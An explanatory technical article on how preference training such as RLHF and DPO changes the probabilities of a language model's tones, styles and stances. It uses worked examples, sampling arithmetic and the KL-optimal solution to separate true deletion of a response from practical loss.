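# How preference training shifts the tone, style and stance of language models, and how to measure the shift

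## What is preference training, and what does it act on?

Preference training adjusts a language model, a neural network that predicts text, using judgements about which of two responses is better. People or another model make these judgements, and the training then makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude owe part of their tone and style to this training. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained several open models with these methods, describes preference training in his RLHF Book as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify.

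Preference training changes the probabilities that a language model assigns to pieces of writing, so we start with how it assigns them.

### From token probabilities to whole responses

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. Writing $u_v$ for the logit of token $v$:

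$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{u_v}}{\sum_w e^{u_w}}$$

Software then draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws the special token that marks the end. Each draw depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

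$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model. Products like this shrink very fast. A fifty-token reply whose every token had a probability of one half would come up, word for word, about once in $10^{15}$ tries. Any exact wording of some length is therefore likely to be a rare event, even for a model whose answers all sound much the same.

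The text users see is rarely sampled from this distribution unadjusted. One common adjustment is to divide every logit by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. Low temperatures shift probability towards tokens that were already likely. For example, if three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1, and 87%, 12% and a little under 2% at temperature 0.5.

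*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced another adjustment, called top-p or nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With $p = 0.9$ and the three tokens above, the first two add up to 91%, so they stay and are rescaled to 73% and 27%, while the third drops to zero. The older top-k method keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. In the paper's experiments, text sampled from GPT-2 without a cutoff drifted into incoherence because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together took up too much of the probability. Searching for the single most probable text was no better, since it produced loops of repetition.

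Both adjustments happen after training and do not change the network. They make training harder to study, because the same model can look varied at one setting and monotonous at another.

### The training stages

A **base model** has learned only to predict text. Its training rewards it for giving a high probability to the token that came next in a huge collection of documents, whether or not the document was polite, correct or useful. In an example from the RLHF Book, Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then other politicians, stray dates and scraps of web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through all the later training stages, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

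The line between a base model and an assistant has blurred somewhat, because some base models see a good deal of assistant-like writing before anyone trains them to be assistants. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of base training for their fully open family of models.

Training after the base model is called **post-training**, and it usually starts with **supervised fine-tuning** (SFT). SFT still trains the model to predict the next token, but on prompts with example responses, and only the response tokens count. Because SFT rewards imitation, an answer that is just as good as the example but worded differently gets no credit. The examples also carry the style of whoever wrote them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022),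 the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, used about 13,000 prompts in this stage, with demonstrations written by hired contractors. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them written by other language models.

RLHF begins with a **reward model**, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is normally a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer. Its training data are comparisons, and the link between numbers and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

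$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$, and $d$ is the lead of $y_1$ over $y_2$.

If two responses have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either. If $y_1$ leads by one point, the judge picks it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt. Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that make people's actual choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser.

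About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT. They ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues say that the result reflects the preferences of a particular group of people, not human values at large. The score also doesn't record why a response earned it, so a point gained by sounding kind counts as much as a point gained by being right.

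The reinforcement learning step of **RLHF** then trains the language model against this score. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (PPO, proximal policy optimization, in the InstructGPT case) shifts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Left to itself this would chase the reward model's mistakes, so the objective includes a penalty:

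$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the **reference model**, a frozen copy of the model from which this step starts, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the trained model, and swapping the two models would give a different number. In effect, the KL term subtracts $2.3\beta$ from the reward of a response that has become ten times as probable as it was in the reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

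So RLHF rewards whatever the reward model scores highly and penalizes the model for moving away from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two purposes for the penalty: to keep the model producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety, so that the model does not settle on a single high-scoring answer. InstructGPT's standard version also mixed further training on ordinary text into this stage to protect the model's skills, so even the change from its SFT model to the finished one is not due to preferences alone.

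**DPO** dispenses with both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact best solution, and used it to rewrite the Bradley-Terry loss in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

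The first term in the large brackets measures how much more probable the preferred response has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. DPO trains the model to increase the first term relative to the second. Each update pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected response's down, and pushes harder on pairs where the second term is still larger. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the terms, it can fall even when both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

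Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and judges prefer one response to the other 95% of the time. To match that rate, the model has to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of about six trillion. Because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, this shift comes to a factor of about 1.34 per token when spread over a hundred tokens.

The last common stage is **reinforcement learning on checkable tasks**, where a program replaces the reward model. In *Lecture 5* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert gives the example of summing all primes below 20, where a response gets a reward of 1 if the extracted answer is 77. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so a curt correct solution receives the same reward as a friendly one. Training on single-turn mathematics usually omits the KL penalty, though the penalty has begun to return in longer tasks where a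 model works as an agent.

Clean cases are rare in practice. Some recipes add a reward for a fixed layout or a penalty for switching languages in the middle of a solution, and Ettinger and colleagues include general chat in this stage, where no program can check which answer is right. Whether training counts as preference training therefore depends on the source of the reward. Its place in the sequence is a poor guide, and the sequence also varies across the recipes below. The details of these recipes come from the RLHF Book, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) for Olmo 3, and *Represented but misread* (2026) for Apertus.

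| Model | Stages after the base model, in order |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | SFT; reward model; RLHF |
| Tülu 3 | SFT; preference training on about 1 million pairs; reinforcement learning on about 10,000 checkable prompts |
| DeepSeek R1 | SFT on reasoning samples; reinforcement learning on checkable tasks; SFT again, on about 800,000 samples; reinforcement learning with checkable and preference rewards together |
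| Olmo 3 Think 7B | SFT; DPO on about 200,000 pairs; reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, without a KL penalty |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | reinforcement learning only |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT; reinforcement learning; DPO; a final alignment stage |

Comparing a base model with the finished product measures the combined effect of all the training stages between them. Isolating the effect of preference training requires the model from just before and just after that stage, and many developers release neither. Olmo 3 is unusual because its developers published the model at every stage.

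### Style, tone and stance as shares of probability

Style is how a text is written: its length, its vocabulary, whether it comes in paragraphs or bullet points. Tone is the attitude it conveys, and stance is the position it takes on a question. Suppose that someone asks a model whether their town should ban leaf blowers. It might reply in any of these ways:

- Bluntly: "Yes. They're loud, and a rake does the same job."
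- Warmly: "That noise can really wear you down, and I'm sorry you have to live with it. I'd support a ban. A rake works fine and lets everybody rest."
- Formally: "A ban appears justified. The noise affects many households, and rakes are an adequate substitute."

The tone changes while the stance stays the same. "No. Big gardens need them" would return to the blunt tone but take the opposite stance. Adding headings and a numbered list to any of these replies would change its style. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) prints a pair of answers that differ in roughly this way. Asked what RLHF is, the SFT version of a Tülu 3 model writes four plain paragraphs, and the version after DPO covers similar ground at greater length, with numbered points and bold labels. This single pair illustrates what "style" means but doesn't prove anything about training in general.

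There are far more than three possible replies, of course. The blunt ones alone run to an astronomical number once every wording counts. The probability that the model answers bluntly is the sum over all of them:

$$P(\text{blunt} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{blunt}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

A tone's share is the total probability of all the replies a model could give in that tone. Somebody has to decide which replies count as blunt, for example, and some will be borderline, but after that the share is a definite number. A stance's share is likewise the total probability of every reply that takes it, whatever the tone. The two shares can move together. If a model's warm replies agree with the user more often than its blunt ones do, training that favours warmth will also shift the model's opinions.

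Suppose that a model's replies to a question are 30% blunt, 20% warm and 50% formal, and that training divides the probability of every blunt reply by 100 and moves the freed probability to the warm replies. The blunt share falls to 0.3% and the warm share rises to 49.7%. Someone who asks the question once a day would have received a blunt reply every three or four days before training, and would receive one about once a year after it. But training has not made any reply impossible, and the probabilities of the blunt replies relative to one another are unchanged.

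Changing the probability of a single token can be enough to produce a change like that. If the blunt replies all open with a token that the other replies do not use, making that token a hundred times less likely makes every blunt reply a hundred times less likely, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training can also move nearly all of a tone's share to one stock phrasing while leaving the share itself unchanged.

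These shares all depend on the prompt. The plain question about leaf blowers shows the model's **default behaviour**, which is how it responds when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular style. Adding "be blunt" to the prompt changes every probability. The model's **steerability** is how reliably it follows such an instruction.

Does preference training only change how likely a model is to use each tone, style and stance, or does it also make the model unable to produce some of them?

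## What would it mean for training to delete a response?

A tone can go missing from a model's replies in at least four ways. Take the blunt answer to the question about leaf blowers:

- Exact zero: the model gives every blunt reply a probability of 0, so no number of attempts would produce one.
- Decoder cut-off: the model opens bluntly with a probability of 5%, but the decoder, the software that draws the tokens, discards everything outside the most likely 90%. Users see only warm and formal replies.
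- Practical loss: all the blunt replies together have a probability of one in ten million. Nothing blocks them, but nobody who asks the question will live to see one.
- Failure on request: someone adds "be blunt, no sympathy" to the prompt, and the reply still opens with "That noise can really wear you down".

Only an exact zero is deletion in the strict sense. The other three matter more to people who use models, and they don't imply one another. A model could be blunt by default only once in ten million replies and still be blunt whenever a user asks it to be. For this reason, *What Is Lost in Post-Training* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) measures default behaviour and steerability separately.

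### Why a softmax never reaches zero

A model's **support** is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. Softmax turns a logit $u$ into $e^u$ divided by a sum, and $e^u$ is positive for every finite $u$. Preference training changes the parameters by finite amounts, so the logits stay finite and every token keeps some probability. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it stays positive too. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*, every finite response that the generation rules allow therefore stays in the support of an ordinary language model.

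An exact zero requires some other mechanism. An operator can mask a token by setting its logit to minus infinity. Rounding can also produce a zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token's probability becomes 0 once its logit is more than about 104 below the highest one. Designers can also replace the softmax. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives softmax as the distribution that maximises the average logit plus a bonus for spreading probability out (the entropy). The slope of that bonus becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so the best distribution always gives every token some probability. Sparsemax uses a bonus with a finite slope there, so it can produce exact zeros. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, it gives the top token a probability of 1 and the other two 0.

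By the same argument, the support also contains answers in Latin verse and strings of random punctuation, so a response can be in the support and still be too unlikely to appear in practice. If a token's logit is 23 below that of a dominant token, its probability is about one in ten billion. If every blunt reply had to start with that token, blunt replies would still be in the support, but someone who asked the question once a day would wait about 27 million years on average to see one.

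**Practical loss** is the more useful notion, and it needs a threshold. Wu and colleagues, who study correct answers rather than tone, pick a small probability $\epsilon$ and count a question as accessible only if the model's chance of answering it correctly exceeds $\epsilon$. Similarly, we can say that bluntness is practically lost on a prompt $x$ when the share of blunt replies, $P(\text{blunt} \mid x)$, falls below $\epsilon$. The threshold makes no sense for a single wording, because even a consistently blunt model will almost never write one particular fifty-token reply.

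### What the decoder removes

Top-k and top-p do produce exact zeros. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) writes both in one form, where $A$ is the set of tokens the rule keeps and $Z$ is their total probability:

$$P_{\text{trunc}}(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \begin{cases} P(v \mid \text{text so far})/Z & \text{if } v \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

These zeros result from the model and decoder together, and a looser decoder setting makes the tokens' probabilities nonzero again. Temperature alone removes no tokens because it only rescales the logits, but some software also applies a cut-off by default.

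*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five open models could have produced each token in human-written fiction, news and encyclopaedia articles under common decoding settings. Top-k ruled out 18% of the human tokens at $k = 10$ and 8% at $k = 50$. Top-p ruled out 8% at $p = 0.9$ and 4% at $p = 0.95$. The typical human token was ranked first or second by the model, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally choose a word that the model ranks much lower. The study compares decoders, not stages of training, so none of this loss can be attributed to preference training.

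A cut-off can, however, magnify what preference training does. Suppose that a model has three possible opening tokens, a warm one at 50%, a formal one at 38% and a blunt one at 12%. With $p = 0.9$ the warm and formal openings reach only 88%, so the blunt one stays. Now let training move the three to 56%, 36% and 8%. The first two reach 92%, and the blunt opening disappears. Its probability in the model fell by a third, but in the sampled text it fell from 12% to zero. (A blunt reply could still get through if it began with a token that the other tones share.)

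### Suppressing one tone or promoting another

Probabilities sum to one, so if the share of warm responses rises, the share of other responses must fall. This makes it hard to tell whether training suppressed a tone or promoted others.

Suppose again that replies start out 30% blunt, 20% warm and 50% formal. Multiplying the probability of every warm reply by six, then rescaling so that the total is 100%, changes the shares to 15% blunt, 60% warm and 25% formal. Dividing the probability of every blunt and formal reply by six and rescaling gives the same shares. The same change can therefore be described as training promoting warmth or as training suppressing everything except warmth.

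Suppressing only bluntness is a different change, and the table compares the two.

| | Before | Warm replies × 6 | Blunt replies ÷ 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt share | 30% | 15% | 6.7% |
| Warm share | 20% | 60% | 26.7% |
| Formal share | 50% | 25% | 66.7% |
| Odds, blunt to warm | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Odds, blunt to formal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Odds, warm to formal | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The odds of blunt to warm fall from 1.5 to 0.25 in both cases, so a study needs a third tone to distinguish the two changes. If the ratio of blunt to formal replies stays the same while warm replies gain on both, the change was in warmth. The absolute shares measure how often users will meet each tone. In the last column, the warm share rises by a third although nothing favoured warmth over formality.

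Another measure is the log-probability of a fixed text, such as one blunt reply, under the model before and after training. This needs no sampling and works for very rare texts, but it tracks one wording rather than a tone. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave small models a short round of SFT and then trained them with DPO on a single prompt, which asked them to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. The notable gains went to "yes" in lower case and to versions with a leading space. Someone measuring only "Yes" would conclude that the model had almost stopped agreeing, but it had mostly switched to other spellings of the same answer.

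Other pairs had worse results. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability went to "Yes". Razin and colleagues trace this to the vectors the network uses to represent its output tokens. DPO pushes along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. The negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share largely cancels out of that difference, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or even opposite word. Preferred responses also lose probability outside these one-token examples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO on held-out test data and finds that preferred and rejected responses both became less likely. Other responses must have become more likely, but we can't tell which from these two scores.

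The arithmetic of a single training step gives part of the answer. Let $\pi_v$ be the probability of token $v$ and let $y$ be the token the model drew. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), a penalty on $y$ changes the logits in these proportions, and a reward reverses the signs:

$$\Delta u_y \propto -\pi_y(1 - \pi_y), \qquad \Delta u_v \propto +\pi_y \pi_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

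If blunt, warm and formal openings have probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, a penalty on the blunt one changes their logits by −0.21, +0.06 and +0.15. The formal logit rises two and a half times as much as the warm one. The odds of the formal opening over the warm one therefore rise too, though neither received a reward, whereas in the table's rescaling those odds did not change. Researchers call this shift towards tokens that are already likely the squeeze effect, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) treats it as one cause of lost variety.

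Rewards seem to narrow a model more than penalties do, though. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems only by penalising wrong answers, and another only by rewarding right ones. With 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model and the penalty-trained version both solved 96.9% of a test set, while the reward-trained version solved 91.2%. These results come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The softmax arithmetic also applies to preference training, but I would not assume that the effects are the same size there. A real network also shares its parameters across tokens, so the logits move less independently than they do in the formula.

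### How often a rare reply turns up

If a tone has share $p$, a single reply misses it with probability $1 - p$, and $n$ independent replies all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Share $p$ | Chance of a sighting in 100 replies | In 1,000 replies | In 10,000 replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance | Expected number in a billion replies |
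|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | about 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | about 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | about 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | about 3 million | 1,000 |

A thousand samples will miss a one-in-a-thousand tone more than a third of the time. So what does an empty sample prove? Set the chance of a complete miss, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% and solve for $p$:

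$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true share were above $3/n$, a sample with no sightings would occur less than one time in twenty. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below $3/n$. For 99% confidence, the bound is $4.6/n$. Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial records no case of some side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature back to 1975. The bound stays above zero for any finite sample. Wu and colleagues calculate that even 8,192 failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of about 3.7 in 10,000.

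A graph can make a rare behaviour look as if it has died out. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which a tool was meant to fail at random, at rates down to one in 10,000. Each test condition at the rare rates had 50 trials, and all 90 conditions at the three lowest rates recorded no failures. A curve through those points falls to zero, but even at a failure rate of one in 1,000, 50 trials have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

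The remedy is to choose the threshold for practical loss first and then derive the sample size from it. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) examines a rule of this kind, in which a threshold of 1% means that an event counts as a "practical zero" after 299 samples in a row without it. The rule is conservative. An event with a true rate of 0.5%, which is below the threshold, passes only 22% of the time, because it usually appears at least once in 299 samples. So one blunt reply in 299 is poor evidence that bluntness is still common.

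A large enough sample can reveal losses that don't show up in single replies. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. On puzzles about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% of questions in one attempt, while the model it started from solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model solved 30% and the original solved 40%. Training had made the model much more reliable on some questions, but it no longer solved others within 1,024 attempts. By the $3/n$ rule, its chance of success on each question it never solved was probably below 0.3% per attempt, which is a practical loss at that threshold but not an exact zero.

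Whether a tone is practically lost also depends on how many replies are counted. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, report that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If each reply had a one-in-a-million chance of being blunt, a person sending messages at that pace, about 1,300 a year, would wait around 750 years on average for a blunt one. At the same rate, a service that answers a billion requests would send about a thousand blunt replies. ChatGPT was already handling 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and OpenAI has since passed a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Tests are far smaller, usually hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If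 the chance were one in ten billion, even a billion requests would have less than a 10% chance of producing a blunt reply.

Real requests are not a billion copies of one question, of course. If request $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one sighting becomes

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

An average share of one in a million could mean that every prompt has that share. It could also mean that one prompt in a thousand has a share of one in a thousand and the rest have practically none. Either way, users would receive about a thousand blunt replies per billion requests. But a researcher who sampled the leaf blower question 10,000 times would almost certainly see no blunt replies in the first situation. In the second, they might see about ten or none, depending on whether that question was one of the rare prompts. With ten million samples, the researcher could tell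 the two situations apart, because there would be around ten blunt replies in the first and either about 10,000 or practically none in the second. Sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, which is why Jones and colleagues mostly compute the probabilities of chosen outputs directly.

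## What does the mathematics of preference training predict?

We can calculate the share each tone would have at the exact optimum of the RLHF objective if we know every tone's share before training and the reward each one earns. Under ideal conditions, the result also holds for DPO, which is derived from the same solution.

### The best trade-off between reward and penalty

Written out for a single prompt $x$, the RLHF objective is

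$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

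This would be a KL divergence if the terms in the denominator added up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

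Training cannot change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and $\beta$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula is older than language models. Dymetman (2026) traces it through statistical physics and control theory in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, and adds the condition that $Z(x)$ must be finite. This condition holds whenever the rewards have an upper limit.

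*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence, and the best model is the posterior, which training approximates. On this reading, a smaller $\beta$ makes the same rewards count as stronger evidence.

If the reward is finite, $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive, so the best model gives a response zero probability only if the reference model already did, just as finite evidence in Bayesian updating never reduces a positive prior to zero. Huang applies this in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model* to a reference model that mixes "aligned" and "unaligned" outputs. If the aligned outputs tend to earn higher rewards, preference training makes the unaligned outputs less likely but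 does not eliminate them.

Softmax can't produce a probability of exactly zero, whatever the training objective. The formula shows that maximising the KL-penalised objective doesn't require one.

A training objective can be designed to rule out a behavior entirely. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. The target distribution is the reference model's distribution with every response that contains a curse removed and the rest rescaled, so the remaining responses keep their relative probabilities. This is equivalent to giving every response that contains a curse a reward of minus infinity.

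### Three tones, worked through

Suppose replies to the leaf blower question are 60% neutral, 30% warm and 10% blunt before preference training, and the reward depends only on tone: 0 for neutral, 1 for warm and −1 for blunt. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the neutral share by $e^0 = 1$, the warm share by $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and the blunt share by $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The results are 0.600, 0.815 and 0.037, which add up to 1.452. Dividing each by this total gives the new shares.

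| Tone | Reward | Before | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 60% | 41% | 21% | 0.009% |
| Warm | 1 | 30% | 56% | 78% | 99.99% |
| Blunt | −1 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 7 in 10 billion |

We can check that the result for $\beta = 1$ is the best trade-off. A warm reply scores 1 point, minus a penalty of 0.63 for having become more probable, which leaves 0.37. A neutral reply scores 0, plus 0.37 for having become less probable. A blunt reply scores −1, plus 1.37 for the same reason. All three totals are 0.37, so moving probability from one tone to another would not improve the overall score.

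Someone who asked the question once a day would see a blunt reply on average about every 40 days at $\beta = 1$, and about every four million years at $\beta = 0.1$. These rewards don't require judges to dislike bluntness very much. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of two points means that judges prefer the warm reply to the blunt one 88% of the time.

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, because only $r/\beta$ enters the formula. Dividing every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. The effect also depends on the starting shares. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates the $\beta$ needed to bring a kind of response to 90% when it earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The required $\beta$ is about 0.23 if the response starts at 10%, and about twice that if it starts at 50%.

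The objective also does little to preserve a tone that has become rare. Deleting the blunt replies and rescaling the rest would lower $J$ by 0.026 at $\beta = 1$ and by less than one part in ten billion at $\beta = 0.1$. The exact optimum still contains blunt replies, but a real training run could lose them completely with no measurable drop in $J$.

The prompt can change these results, because both the reference probabilities and the rewards depend on it. Huang suggests that if the reference model strongly favours an unwanted kind of output on some prompts, those prompts could still elicit it after training. Suppose that adding "be blunt" raises the reference model's blunt share to 99%, with 0.7% neutral and 0.3% warm, and leaves the rewards unchanged. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model would still be blunt 96% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ it would be blunt less than once in a million replies.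 The instruction would work at the smaller $\beta$ only if the reward model gave higher rewards for following it.

### Proportions within a tone

The rewards in this example depend only on tone, which leads to a prediction that researchers can test. Every blunt reply gets the same multiplier, $e^{r_{\text{blunt}}/\beta}/Z(x)$. If we divide the probability of one blunt reply by the total for all blunt replies, the multiplier cancels:

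$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{P^*(\text{blunt} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{blunt} \mid x)} \qquad \text{for every blunt reply } y$$

Preference training can therefore cut the share of blunt replies by a factor of a hundred million without changing the mix of content among those that remain. If a third of the blunt replies mentioned rakes before training, a third of them still would afterward.

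A researcher with access to both models can test this on a handful of texts. The formula gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

If the reward depends only on tone, the left-hand side should be the same for every blunt reply to a given prompt. In the example it is −1.4 at $\beta = 1$ and −18.8 at $\beta = 0.1$. If it varies among those replies, either the reward depended on something besides tone or training didn't reach the optimum.

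In practice, rewards are likely to vary among blunt replies, because reward models also respond to features such as length, layout and correctness. If blunt replies with a numbered list earned half a point more than those without one, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds that a blunt reply contains a list by $e^{5}$, or about 150. A study that measured only the overall share of blunt replies would miss this change.

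### How a modest majority takes over

Suppose that a share $p$ of judges prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$. A reward model that fits these judgements exactly has a gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ between the two scores. Putting this gap into the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

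*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves a version of this result and reports that $\beta$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. Values in that range raise the judges' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows the share left for the less popular of two responses that were equally likely before training.

| Judges who prefer the more popular response | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
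|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 55% | 45% | 12% | 2 in a billion |
| 60% | 40% | 1.7% | 2.5 in $10^{18}$ |
| 80% | 20% | 1 in a million | 6 in $10^{61}$ |

If a model is equally likely to give either of two responses before training, its response rates after training match the judges' preferences only at $\beta = 1$. Slocum and colleagues argue that smaller values also reduce variety where nobody holds a strong view, and that the best model would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time. Their formula only partly supports this. If judges are exactly split, training doesn't change the odds between the synonyms at any $\beta$. If 51% of judges prefer one word, the other still has a 40% share at $\beta = 0.1$ and becomes rare only when $\beta$ is close to 0.01.

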